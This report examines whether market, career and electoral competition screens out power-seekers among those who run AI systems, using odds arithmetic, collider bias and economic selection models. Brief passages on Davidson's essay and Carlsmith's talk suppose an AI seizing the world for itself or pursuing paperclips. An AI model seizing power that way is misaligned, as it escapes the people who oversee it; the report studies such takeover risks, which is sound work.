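# Whether competition filters out power-seekers among those who run AI systems

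## What does it mean to say that competition filters out power-seekers?

Some of the people who build, buy or direct artificial intelligence (AI) systems may want to use them to gain control over others. The damage they could do depends partly on whether they get the strongest systems. One hopeful view is that ordinary competition in markets, careers and elections keeps most of them from getting those systems. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied parts of this question for decades, mostly without considering AI.

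The strongest version of this view is that someone who wants power over other people makes a bad partner, employer and supplier. They break agreements when it benefits them, take advantage of firms that cannot easily leave, and drive off good staff. The people affected notice or hear about it, and those who have a choice take their money, labour or votes elsewhere. This can work even if nobody has the public good in mind. Reaching the top of a large company or a government also takes a long career, during which colleagues, investors and boards have many chances to say no. Even a mild preference for decent people might add up over that many decisions.

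A related argument concerns ability rather than reputation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that the ability and the motive to cause mass destruction "may even be negatively correlated". His example is a biological attack. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a steady temperament and a career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. One could extend this argument, though Amodei does not, to say that people with the patience and skill to run something large might have better things to do than subjugate others. The extended argument is weaker because a capable person can gain a great deal from controlling others but nothing from releasing a plague. Amodei expects AI to break the link between ability and motive even for plagues, by giving an expert's ability to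 people without an expert's discipline, and he worries more about established actors who would use AI to take power.

The opposite claim is that competition for powerful positions favours the people who want them most. On this view, people who would find command a burden do not apply, while those who crave it work longer, give up more for it and, if they have few scruples, use means that their rivals rule out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a talk titled *Can Goodness Compete?*, describes the general worry that power wins competitions and is not the same thing as goodness. Davidson (2025), in a research note that he labels as rough, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that people willing to take over are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours,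 also considers it quite likely that people willing to seize power will have other bad traits. It mentions that reaching such a position might instead select for unusual competence, or that someone might take power reluctantly as the lesser of two evils, but does not find this compelling. Davidson and 80,000 Hours are describing what power-seekers are like, and the claim that such people also tend to win needs separate evidence.

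Both claims could be true, because they concern different contests. A café owner who picks a bad supplier loses money but can switch next month. Party members, shareholders or officers who raise someone to command may find the choice much harder to reverse, because they have given that person power over them. Whether competition filters out power-seekers therefore depends largely on what the people choosing can see beforehand and whether they can still back out afterwards.

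### Who operates an AI system

In this report, an operator is a person or organisation that decides what purposes an AI system serves, whether it trained the model, bought access to it or governs its use. Operators that train their own models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are developers. Anthropic uses "operators" more narrowly in the constitution it wrote to guide Claude's behaviour, where the word means the companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, usually to build products. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the wider sense when it warns that AI that reliably did what its operators wanted would still give immense power to whoever controlled it.

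Operators in this sense have little in common except that they run AI systems, and they face different kinds of competition, as the table shows.

| Operator | What it competes for | Who can turn it down |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a developer | The post itself, then capital, staff, chips and customers | Directors, investors, employees, customers |
| Business customer building on someone else's model | Sales in its own market | Its customers and lenders, and the developer that sells it access |
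| Ministry or armed force | Budget and remit, against other parts of the state | Political leaders and the legislature, with voters at one remove |
| Head of government | Office | Voters and party colleagues or, in an autocracy, a ruling circle |
| One person running an open-weight model | Nothing, as far as the model is concerned | Nobody, once they have the hardware |

Anyone with suitable machines can run an open-weight model without permission, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced. The user may have a job and a reputation to protect, but doesn't need a customer's or board's approval to start. At the other extreme, the head of an AI developer has won at least two contests, one inside an organisation and one in the market.

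An operator can be a person or an organisation, so it also matters which one a contest removes. A firm can fail while its founder raises money for the next one, and a board can dismiss a chief executive while the firm carries on with the same models. Evidence that bad firms fail therefore does not by itself show that the people who ran them lose their influence.

The operators who cause the most worry are near the top of large institutions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, identifies the biggest risks as coming from leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic states with large datacentres, and then AI companies, including his own. Among those who fear deliberate power-seeking, some worry mostly about the head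 of an AI laboratory and others mostly about a head of state, according to *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, a forum post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile. The hopeful argument relies on pressure from customers and rivals, but that pressure is strongest on ordinary businesses that buy AI services, which are on none of these lists. Heads of state and generals gain their positions in other ways.

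### What counts as seeking power

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. By that definition nearly everyone seeks some power, including job applicants and trade unions. Here, a power-seeker is someone who tries to gain more control over others than the law and the consent of those affected allow.

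Ordinary ambition and the desire for profit fall outside the definition of power-seeking. A deputy who persuades the board to make her chief executive is ambitious, but she would be a power-seeker on a small scale if she forged the board's minutes to get the job. Similarly, a developer that wins customers with a better and cheaper product may become very powerful and drive its rivals out of business, but its customers will have agreed to every step. If it blackmails an official to keep a rival's product off the market, it is seeking power in the sense meant here, even though its motive is still money. The same person can be both greedy and power-seeking, but a market that punishes one trait doesn't necessarily punish the other.

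Anthropic's constitution gives three questions for judging whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. Does the person use methods widely recognised as fair, such as building better products or winning elections? Is the power still subject to courts, elections, a free press or some other check? Does the person act openly? The constitution also says that normal life involves seeking legitimate power and advantage in countless ways.

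Whether anyone else loses power, and on what scale, does not settle whether an act is a power grab in the sense that counts here. Anyone who wins a promotion over a colleague or a licence from a competitor takes power from somebody, usually by fair means. Loss and scale do clearly matter to how bad a power grab is. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models respond to requests for help with shifting power. Across 24 models, refusals averaged 3.1% when the user gained power at no one's expense, 14.5% when the user wanted another party to lose power, and 23.6% when the user took power from that party. The last figure is 6 percentage points above the sum of the other two, so the models treated taking power as worse than a gain and a loss put together. They also refused far more often when the loser was a whole society (41.3%) than when it was one individual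 (13.8%).

The definition is imprecise. Rulers write laws, and laws can lag behind what AI makes possible, as Anthropic's constitution acknowledges. Where the law permits too much, the definition depends mostly on consent, which is hard to observe in people who are afraid to object. The definition also leaves out concentrations of power that nobody planned, which no filter on motives would prevent. Some people who worry about AI and power are thinking of these, according to the forum post on the 80,000 Hours profile.

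### Stand-ins for the intention to seize power

Hardly anyone has measured the intention to seek power. People who have it gain by hiding it, and most never get an opportunity that would reveal it. Martorell and colleagues describe the work on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical. The studies that bear on whether competition filters out such people therefore measure other things instead, such as the "dark traits" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (cold manipulation), psychopathy and sadism; disagreeableness, the tendency to be selfish, rude and quarrelsome; or cheating in laboratory games where a player can earn a little more by lying.

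One argument for using dark traits in this way is that people who have them plausibly raise the risk of catastrophe when they hold power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* attributes this argument to David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, and gives Hitler and Stalin as examples of leaders who plausibly had these traits strongly. But Althaus and Baumann also want better measures of the traits, and good tests of those measures, before institutions use them to exclude anyone.

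Davidson argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom than on what they want in the long run. A questionnaire about vanity or callousness measures that only indirectly. Many bullying managers would never consider a coup, while a mild, conscientious official who looks harmless on every scale might decide that in an emergency the rules no longer bind someone with the right aims. So a finding that narcissists win promotion more often is evidence about power-seekers only if power-seekers are more common among narcissists than among other people. That link is plausible, and Davidson and 80,000 Hours both rely on something like it, but neither offers data for it. Its strength is unknown, and if it is weak, both reassuring and alarming findings about narcissists are weaker evidence about power-seekers.

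### Selection and restraint

Checking applicants' driving records is a form of selection, because it changes who drives a company's buses. Fitting a speed limiter is a form of restraint, because it caps any driver's speed without changing the driver. If the company's buses seldom speed, a passenger cannot tell which method is responsible, and may find out only when somebody removes the limiter.

A filter, in the strict sense, is a form of selection in which some actors pass, others fail, and power-seekers pass at a different rate from everyone else. That rate can be higher or lower, so a contest that power-seekers win more often than other people is also a filter, though it selects in their favor.

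Much of what has kept power-seekers in check looks like restraint by other people rather than selection. Forethought observes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Stead and Hobbs write that company leaders have needed the support of boards and senior executives, and Anthropic's constitution says that illegitimate grabs for power have needed "many hands", any of whom can refuse. If AI systems come to do these people's work, restraint weakens but selection works no better or worse than before. This is a reason to be careful with reassuring history. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but Forethought attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. If that is right, the rarity of coups is little evidence of what motivates the people who hold office.

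Some arrangements both filter people out and restrain those who remain. An election can remove a minister, and the prospect of one keeps the minister careful in the meantime. Selecting people before they take power will also miss motives that form afterwards, because power may change the person who holds it. 80,000 Hours treats this as a separate danger from bad people reaching the top, since leaders who start with good intentions lose the incentive to serve others once their position is secure.

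### What hangs on the answer

How widely to share strong AI depends a good deal on who would use it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls democratised access the best path forward, and a working filter would make that path safer, since few of the operators with much to gain from misuse would be power-seekers. Forethought offers a different reason for wide access. If everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could hold it back. This argument relies on people restraining one another, so it could hold even if every filter failed, but it requires roughly equal capabilities. Wide access also has a drawback, because people who download a model haven't had to pass an interview, win an election or get a board's approval, so whatever protection those filters offer doesn't apply to them.

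Competition's failure to filter out power-seekers would not make narrow access the safe choice, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, says that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. If contests for high office and top jobs favour power-seekers, then reserving the strongest systems for the winners gives them to some of the people least suited to have them. Safety would then depend on other measures, including checks on customers, limits on what models will help with, and outside scrutiny of the leaders themselves. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe and, when it is not, giving them to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, so that no single actor gets far ahead.

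## How much can a filter change who ends up in control?

Suppose that 1,000 people want to run AI companies and that 50 of them, or 5%, are power-seekers. Directors and investors accept 20% of the power-seekers and 40% of everyone else. That leaves 10 power-seekers and 380 others, so the power-seekers' share has fallen to about 2.6%. If the directors and investors were ten times stricter, accepting 2% and 4%, they would let through one power-seeker and 38 others, which is the same share. For a given pool of candidates, the power-seekers' final share depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, so reducing both rates by the same factor doesn't change it.

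### The odds formula

Call the power-seekers' pass rate *a* and everyone else's *b*. The odds that a candidate is a power-seeker are the number of power-seekers divided by the number of others, here 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The filter multiplies those odds by *a*/*b*:

odds among survivors = starting odds × (*a*/*b*)

In the example *a*/*b* is 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 38, which is one person in 39, or 2.6%. Doctors use the same rule to interpret test results. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives it as Bayes' formula, in which the odds of disease after a test equal the odds beforehand times a "likelihood ratio". This ratio compares how often sick and healthy people get that result.

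When one filter follows another, their ratios multiply. Suppose a career has five promotions, and at each one 30% of power-seekers and 20% of their colleagues move up. Few people would notice a ratio of 1.5 at any single stage, but over five stages it multiplies the odds that someone is a power-seeker by 7.6, which raises the share of power-seekers from 5% to about 29%. Five filters with a ratio of 0.5 would instead cut that share from 5% to about 0.16%.

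This assumes that each ratio still holds among people who have passed the earlier stages, which is often doubtful. Suppose a first interview exposes half of all power-seekers and no later interview exposes any of the rest. The first interview then has a ratio of 0.5 and every later one a ratio of 1, so five interviews filter out no more power-seekers than one. Pass rates can also shift with the mix of candidates. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which medical tests gave more false alarms where the disease was more common. A board that already includes power-seekers might likewise judge candidates differently from one that doesn't.

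Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for the people who run AI systems, so the figures in these examples are invented. The formula applies to these people as it does to anyone else.

### A low share among many operators

Even if a filter leaves only 2.6% of operators as power-seekers, a group of 50 will probably include at least one. If whether one operator is a power-seeker is independent of whether the others are, the chance that none of the 50 is a power-seeker is 0.974^50, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one is about 73%. In general, for a share *p* and *N* operators, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table applies this formula to several filters, each starting from a 5% share.

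| Ratio *a*/*b* at each filter | Share after one filter | Share after five filters | Chance of at least one power-seeker among 50 operators, after five filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.16% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1 (no effect) | 5% | 5% | 92% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% | 7.8% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 29% | over 99% |

A mildly helpful filter barely changes the last column, even after five rounds. A single filter would bring the chance down to 10% only if power-seekers passed it about one twenty-fifth as often as everyone else.

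Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to agents who want to serve the common good but may mistake a harmful project for a good one. If each agent has roughly a one-in-six chance of making that mistake, the odds are about even that at least one of four will go ahead. A filter that removed every selfish operator would leave this danger in place.

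The number of people with access can therefore matter as much as how trustworthy they are. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a technology that lets anyone destroy a city, and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. Those people are destroyers more than power-seekers, but the same arithmetic applies to power-seekers. Bostrom expects screening to help most while a dangerous technology still needs specialist skill and equipment, since an employer can check the staff of a few laboratories. Once the technology spreads, the same checks miss most of the people who have it.

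Real operators are also unlikely to be independent of one another. They hire from the same places, raise money from the same investors and copy what works. If that makes them alike, it is more likely both that none of the 50 is a power-seeker and that several are, though the expected number stays at about 1.3.

### Weighting operators by what they control

A headcount gives a small firm that rents a chatbot the same weight as a company with its own datacentres. Suppose instead that five of the 50 operators hold 80% of the computing power, and that the filter works well on small firms but badly on large ones. As a result, 1% of the small operators and 10% of the large ones are power-seekers. By headcount, the share of power-seekers is 1.9%, lower than in the earlier example. Weighted by computing power, it is 8.2%, and the chance that at least one of the five large operators is a power-seeker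 is 41%.

The market for computing power seems concentrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a few cloud providers as controlling the infrastructure that AI development needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, that one country, company or even person ends up with almost all global power. One route it describes is growth that keeps speeding up, which would make a small early lead proportionally larger even if everybody followed the same path.

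Operators' shares of resources can change long after a filter has determined which operators remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the US economy had grown at 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3%, it would now be roughly the size of Germany's. Suppose power-seeking operators grew at 3% a year and others at 1.5%, because the power-seekers will do things that others won't. Over 70 years, the ratio of the power-seekers' resources to everyone else's would become 2.8 times as large, even if nobody entered or left. AI companies grow much faster than national economies, so a similar gap could open within a few years.

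A large weighted share is not enough to predict disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument that concentrated influence leads to catastrophe also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. The weighted share measures how much power would be in the wrong hands if those means did fail.

### Why power-seekers in office may look incompetent

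Competition on ability would keep out many power-seekers if hunger for power and lack of ability went together. The way people reach office can make the two traits seem linked even when they are unrelated. Someone who has worked under a domineering but incompetent manager, for example, may get this impression.

In a simple model, everyone rolls one die for ability and another for drive for power, and posts go to people whose total is nine or more. The two rolls are independent, but among officeholders, those with a drive of 6 have an average ability of 4.5, while those with a drive of 4 average 5.5, because people with less drive needed more ability to reach nine. An observer who met only officeholders would find a correlation of −0.5 between drive and ability, and might conclude that power-hungry people are less able than others. Yet officeholders with a drive of 6 are abler than the public,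 whose average is 3.5. The contest also strongly favours drive. If power-seekers are the people who rolled a 6 for drive, they make up 17% of the population and 40% of officeholders.

Statisticians call this collider bias or Berkson's paradox. HDR UK, a British health-data institute, illustrates it with film stars in *We should be cautious about associations of patient characteristics with COVID-19 outcomes*. If looks and talent each help people succeed in Hollywood, the better-looking stars will usually be the weaker actors, even if looks and talent are unrelated in everyone else. The effect can be strongest in the middle ranks. *Berkson Goes to College* describes an invented college that admits students above one total score and loses those above a somewhat higher one to better colleges. Among the students who remain, maths and verbal scores have a correlation of about −0.8. Ability and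 drive would show a similar negative correlation in a middling office whose ablest and most driven staff have left for better posts.

Researchers can make this mistake too. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on how top performers develop in fields such as science, music, sport and chess, and reported that early and peak performance are negatively correlated among the best adults. Michel Nivard objected that the two are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the sign (quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias*, 2025). *Studying the Best Can Mislead* shows with simulations and career data from chess and athletics that selection alone can create such apparent trade-offs.

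The correlation is not always negative, however. According to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020), the sign depends on how the two traits combine. It is negative when one trait can make up for the other, as in the dice example. If candidates must pass a test of ability and then a separate contest of drive, the chances of passing multiply and the traits stay unrelated among the winners. If each trait helps much more when combined with the other, the correlation turns positive. *Beyond Berkson* (2025) proves that a third route to selection can also flip the sign. For instance, a family firm that gives posts to heirs with neither ability nor drive could make the two traits appear to go together.

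So the competence of power-seekers in office, whether high or low, is weak evidence about the competence of power-seekers in general. Studies of managers' personalities have the same limitation if they include only people who got the job. Better evidence would come from measuring competence and power-seeking before anyone competes, then following the losers as well as the winners.

### The person who would actually take over

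The average officeholder may be the wrong person to study. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself, and considers only the people and AIs that would actually do it. If people are ranked by how good their values are, and those below some cut-off would take power if they could, then what most people are like matters little. Davidson argues that because human morality varies so widely, the worst people could be far worse than average, and the selection for bad values could be very strong.

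How much a filter for dark traits can change depends on how much more willing people with those traits are to seize power, which Davidson does not estimate. In the original version, from January 2025, Davidson wrote that people willing to take over are "likely dark triad", a label for the dark traits other than sadism. In the May revision, Davidson says only that they are more likely than others to have such traits. Suppose 5% of powerful people have strong dark traits. The weaker claim holds if those people are at all more willing than their peers to seize power, but they would have to be over 19 times as willing to make up most of the people who would do it. If they were ten times as willing, they would make up about a third, and the rest might well have passed a personality test.

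Davidson also qualifies the argument, saying that a cut-off on good values is "not quite the right way to think about it" because a person's regard for rules matters more than their long-term goals. Someone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to want control whether their goals are good or bad. Davidson says this about AI, but the point applies equally to people. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that whoever carried it out had little regard for rules, and weaker evidence about what they meant to do next.

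The second qualification is that a cruel person may treat people better once in control. Davidson suggests that many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, and that a world leader with amazing technology and plenty of everything has less to gain from mistreating anyone. One reader replied on LessWrong that past conquerors treated some people well because they needed their cooperation, and that a ruler who could replace those people with AI would lose that reason for restraint. Another reader answered that most human desires beyond physical ones are about other people, so a ruler would still want them around, though the first pointed out that some rulers want others around to cower. Davidson's suggestion has some force for greedy rulers, since a person who has everything need not steal, but little for rulers who enjoy revenge or domination, whom Davidson also expects to find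 among those who take over.

### What makes a filter strong

Judging by the arithmetic, four features move a filter's ratio far from 1. They strengthen the filter in whichever direction it already works, so a contest that favours power-seekers will favour them more if it has these features.

The people choosing who runs an AI system can screen out power-seekers only if something about them looks different from other candidates. A power-seeker who behaves impeccably until appointed is as likely to pass as anyone else. Bostrom raises similar points about stopping attacks: how long the preparations take, how easily others can observe them, and whether they differ from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. For example, buying large numbers of chips looks the same whatever the buyer intends.

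**Many rivals.** A board with one plausible candidate will probably appoint that candidate, whatever it has noticed about them. More rivals let the board be choosier, but they also make it harder to win without the traits the contest rewards. In the dice example, people with a drive of 6 are 3.3 times as likely as everyone else to reach a total of nine. If fiercer competition raises the total needed to win to eleven, they are ten times as likely to reach it and make up two-thirds of the winners.

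A filter has less effect when people who fail it can still gain or keep power. In the earlier example, directors accepted 20% of power-seekers and 40% of others, so power-seekers passed at 0.5 times the rate of others. If half of the people the directors reject get the same power anyway, through a friendly investor or another company, the pass rates become 60% and 70%. The ratio rises to 0.86, which is closer to having no filter at all. A fine or a year of poor results has even less effect on who is in control if the same person stays in charge.

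Repeating a filter helps when each round can catch people the last one missed and the rounds come often enough. In an interview posted by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will automatically carry over to AI speed. Voters who choose a leader every four years get no second round if, between elections, that leader gains an advantage in AI so large that rivals can no longer stop the leader.

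## Does market competition remove firms run by people who want power?

If markets remove firms whose owners care more about power than profit, they might do it faster than elections remove leaders who seek power, because a firm has to cover its costs all the time and elections happen only every few years. Nobody would have to judge an owner's character, either. Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether markets select firms this way, and what they select for.

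### Survival by profit

Economists have long described firms as if they maximised profit, although nobody who runs a business can know in advance which decision will earn the most. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, offered a way to reconcile the two: firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended or understood. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of the roads. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and someone who saw only them might mistake their luck for good planning.

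Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm gains resources and expands if it behaves, even by accident, as a well-informed profit-maximiser would. Any other firm, he argued, tends to lose resources and lasts only as long as someone outside keeps putting money in. Blume and Easley (2008) quote his argument in their survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*.

To apply to power-seekers, the argument needs another premise, that running a firm for power earns less than running it for profit. If that is true, power-seekers' firms will shrink or close, and power-seekers will control less and less of the economy. Neither Alchian nor Friedman was writing about power, and neither gives a reason to believe this premise.

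In Alchian's account, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If all the serious contenders in AI were power-seekers, one of them would still win, even if their taste for power reduced their firms' profits.

Luck can also keep a firm ahead for years. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a decade of leading an industry isn't necessarily evidence that a company is well run, let alone evidence of its founder's motives. Other firms may copy the company anyway, because managers who are unsure what works tend to imitate whatever successful companies have in common. If a few celebrated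 founders are domineering, younger founders may adopt the style whether or not it helped.

### Owners who pay for their tastes

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker explained how competition could remove firms run by people with a motive that lowers profits. He was writing about discrimination rather than the desire for power. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) sets out his argument. An employer with a "taste for discrimination" against women hires fewer of them than would be profitable, and pays more for equally skilled men. A competitor without that taste hires the women, produces at lower cost and eventually drives the discriminating firm out of business.

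Like an employer who discriminates, an owner who enjoys controlling people may be spending the firm's money on a personal taste. They might promote a loyal engineer over a better one, turn away investors who want a seat on the board, or pay for political friendships that do nothing for the business. A rival who cares only about profit avoids these costs. This is the best argument that markets filter out power-seekers, but Becker limited it to competitive markets. Employers who face little competition can keep discriminating indefinitely, and a dominant AI company could likewise bear the costs of its owner's love of control.

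The deregulation of American banking let economists test Becker's idea. Until the 1970s only twelve states let banks open branches freely statewide, and the rest lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, compared the pay of bank employees with that of other workers, before and after the change, in states that had deregulated and states that had not. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by only 3%, which suggests that banks sheltered from competition had been sharing their extra profits mainly with men. Women's share of managerial jobs rose by about four percentage points. Banking's share of each state's workforce did not fall significantly, so lower overall demand for bank staff doesn't seem to explain the results.

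Black also describes a study of American manufacturing from 1977 to 1994, conducted with Elizabeth Brainerd. They compared industries that a few firms had dominated with industries that were already competitive. When imports' share of the market rose by ten percentage points, the pay gap that education and age could not explain shrank by about 6.6% more in the dominated industries than in the competitive ones.

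Both studies support Becker's claim that competition makes prejudice more expensive. But they measured pay and jobs, not whether prejudiced owners lost their firms. A bank manager who used to favour men may have stopped because it became too expensive, while remaining prejudiced and keeping the job. Competition would then have changed the manager's behaviour without removing the manager. Similarly, a power-seeker who behaves well only while rivals are close behind may stop doing so if competition weakens.

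### What seeking power costs

Becker's argument covers power-seeking that costs the firm money, and some does not. An owner may intend to use the firm's AI systems later to take control of something larger. Until then, the best preparation is to run the business well, so the firm's accounts would look the same as those of a public-spirited rival. Competition then removes power-seekers at the same rate as other owners, though among power-seekers it favours the patient and competent.

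Some power-seeking is profitable. A company that spies on its rivals saves on research, and one that bribes a minister to write the licensing rules in its favour can shut out competitors and charge more. If nobody catches them, such firms earn more and grow faster than honest ones, so the market selects for this behaviour.

A founder who wants power might lose money by employing loyal but mediocre deputies, make it back through bribery, and save the largest plans for later. Whether the market works against that founder depends on the net effect on the firm's profits, which nobody has measured for AI companies. Among people already near the top, the net cost is probably low, because most owners who lost a lot of money pursuing power will have failed by then.

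### How quickly markets sort firms

Even when power-seeking loses money, the market may take too long to remove it. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that economists who use market selection to justify assuming that firms maximise profits should study the selection itself. Blume and Easley report that Sidney Winter tried to do so in 1971, with a model in which firms innovate, fund their growth from their own earnings and go out of business.

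How fast competition filters out power-seekers depends on how much less they earn. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest all their earnings. One owner cares only about profit and earns 10% a year, while the other seeks power and earns 8%. It takes 38 years for the power-seeker's firm to fall to half the size of its rival. With returns of 20% and 10%, it takes eight years. If a company can get so far ahead in AI within a few years that rivals can no longer stop it, a handicap of two percentage points will hardly matter.

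A power-seeker with wealthy backers can also run a firm at a loss for a long time. Friedman treated outside money as an exception, but many young technology companies depend on it, and taxes fund ministries and armed forces. When investors cover a founder's losses, they have to do the filtering that customers would otherwise do, and they have to rely partly on what the founder tells them.

Some economists doubt that profit-maximisers survive. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner about firms facing uncertainty. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail at some point, while firms following certain other rules have a chance of lasting forever. Money paid to shareholders cannot cover losses in a bad year. An owner who wants a powerful company more than a large personal income might well keep the money in the firm.

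### Patience against good judgement

Blume and Easley's own work is about investors rather than firms, and it gives an exact condition for who survives. In their model, investors repeatedly decide how much of their wealth to consume and how to bet the rest on uncertain events. Two things determine who ends up with the wealth. One is patience, which the model expresses as a discount factor. Someone with a factor of 0.95 values consumption next year at 95% of the same consumption now. The other is how accurate the investor's beliefs are. Together they make up a survival index:

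survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The error is the average, over all possible events, of the natural logarithm of the event's true probability divided by the probability the investor gives it. The average is weighted by the true probabilities. The error is zero if the investor's beliefs are perfect and positive otherwise. An investor whose index is lower than someone else's eventually consumes almost nothing, because the wealth has moved to others.

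Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of succeeding each year. One owner knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95. Their error is zero, so their index is log(0.95), or about −0.051. A second owner has a discount factor of 0.98 but thinks the chance is 60%. This owner's error is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. Since log(0.98) is about −0.020, their index is about −0.041. The second owner has the higher index and eventually takes over, despite misjudging the odds every year, because they spend a smaller share of their winnings.

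The patient owner in this example would still win with any belief between 50% and about 62%. But the takeover is slow. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption, the ratio of the second owner's consumption to the first's doubles about every 65 years on average.

The index does not depend on what the owner wants the money for. People who want houses, holidays and an inheritance for their children draw their wealth down. Someone who wants money as a means to control others has a reason to keep nearly all of it invested, as a person with a discount factor close to 1 would. If power-seekers are more patient in this sense, the market favours them. Blume and Easley do not study whether they are, and plenty of people who crave power are impulsive.

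The condition assumes complete markets, in which investors can bet on every possible event at every date, and an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete. Their 2008 survey gives an example with two equally patient investors who can buy only one asset. One correctly expects it to return twice the money invested, and the other expects three times. The optimist therefore saves more, and by the tenth period the accurate investor has about 2.5% of their combined wealth. The accurate investor would have survived if there had been a way to bet directly against the optimist.

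Real markets are far from complete. Someone who suspects that a founder plans to misuse an AI system would struggle to find a contract that pays out if they are right. Without one, being right about the founder doesn't make them richer, so the market doesn't move resources from people who trust the founder to people who don't.

A contest can also end before its long-run result appears. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, each person bets on their own coin and doubles whatever they put on the correct side. Suppose the coins land heads 60% of the time. A careful bettor puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, so their stake grows by a fifth after heads and shrinks by a fifth after tails. An overconfident bettor puts 90% on heads. Over many tosses, the overconfident bettors lose nearly everything. But after five tosses, about 8% of them have seen five heads and multiplied their stakes by 19,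 while no careful bettor has done better than 2.5 times. If the contest ends then because someone has a decisive lead, the winner is very likely to be a lucky overconfident bettor, provided enough of them entered. A person who mainly wants to come first may therefore find the riskier bet attractive.

### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive a very long competition even if everyone had equally capable AI working for them. One reason to think they could is what Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that a person with good values can gather resources in whatever way a ruthless competitor does and then use them differently. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian and an AI that only wants to make paperclips would fight and bargain in the same way and differ only in what they built at the end. If this held for people, power-seekers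 would have neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. Someone who refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies to choose from, and someone who considers whether a plan would cause suffering may lose to a rival who never thinks about it.

Carlsmith worries most about "locust-like" values, meaning a desire to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most competitors have a reason to make a deal to avoid a wasteful race, because they want something to be left over at the end, but someone with locust-like values wants the race itself. Carlsmith also suggests that pressure towards such values can build up gradually, as those who come to want resources for their own sake outcompete those who want them for something else. The survival index supports the same conclusion, since someone who spends only on further growth is as patient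 as an investor can be.

The talk explores the very long term, including races to settle other galaxies, and its argument applies only partly to today's companies. Courts and police make lying and stealing riskier for a firm than for a competitor nobody could punish. A firm's employees and customers can also leave.

Restricting competition is the obvious remedy, and Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a lot of restriction, at least against locust-like values. But enforcing such limits takes a lot of power over everyone else, and Carlsmith warns of tyranny, stagnation and the vices of guilds and monopolies. An agency that could decide which AI companies may grow would attract power-seekers.

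### Whether competition worsens behaviour

Competition can change how people act without removing anyone. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) describes an old disagreement about whether competition makes people behave more or less morally. Adam Smith expected markets to civilise people, while some economists now argue that competitive pressure rewards practices such as child labour, tax evasion and corruption. In a well-known experiment, fewer people gave up money to save a mouse's life when trading in a market than when deciding alone, but follow-up studies with other designs gave mixed results.

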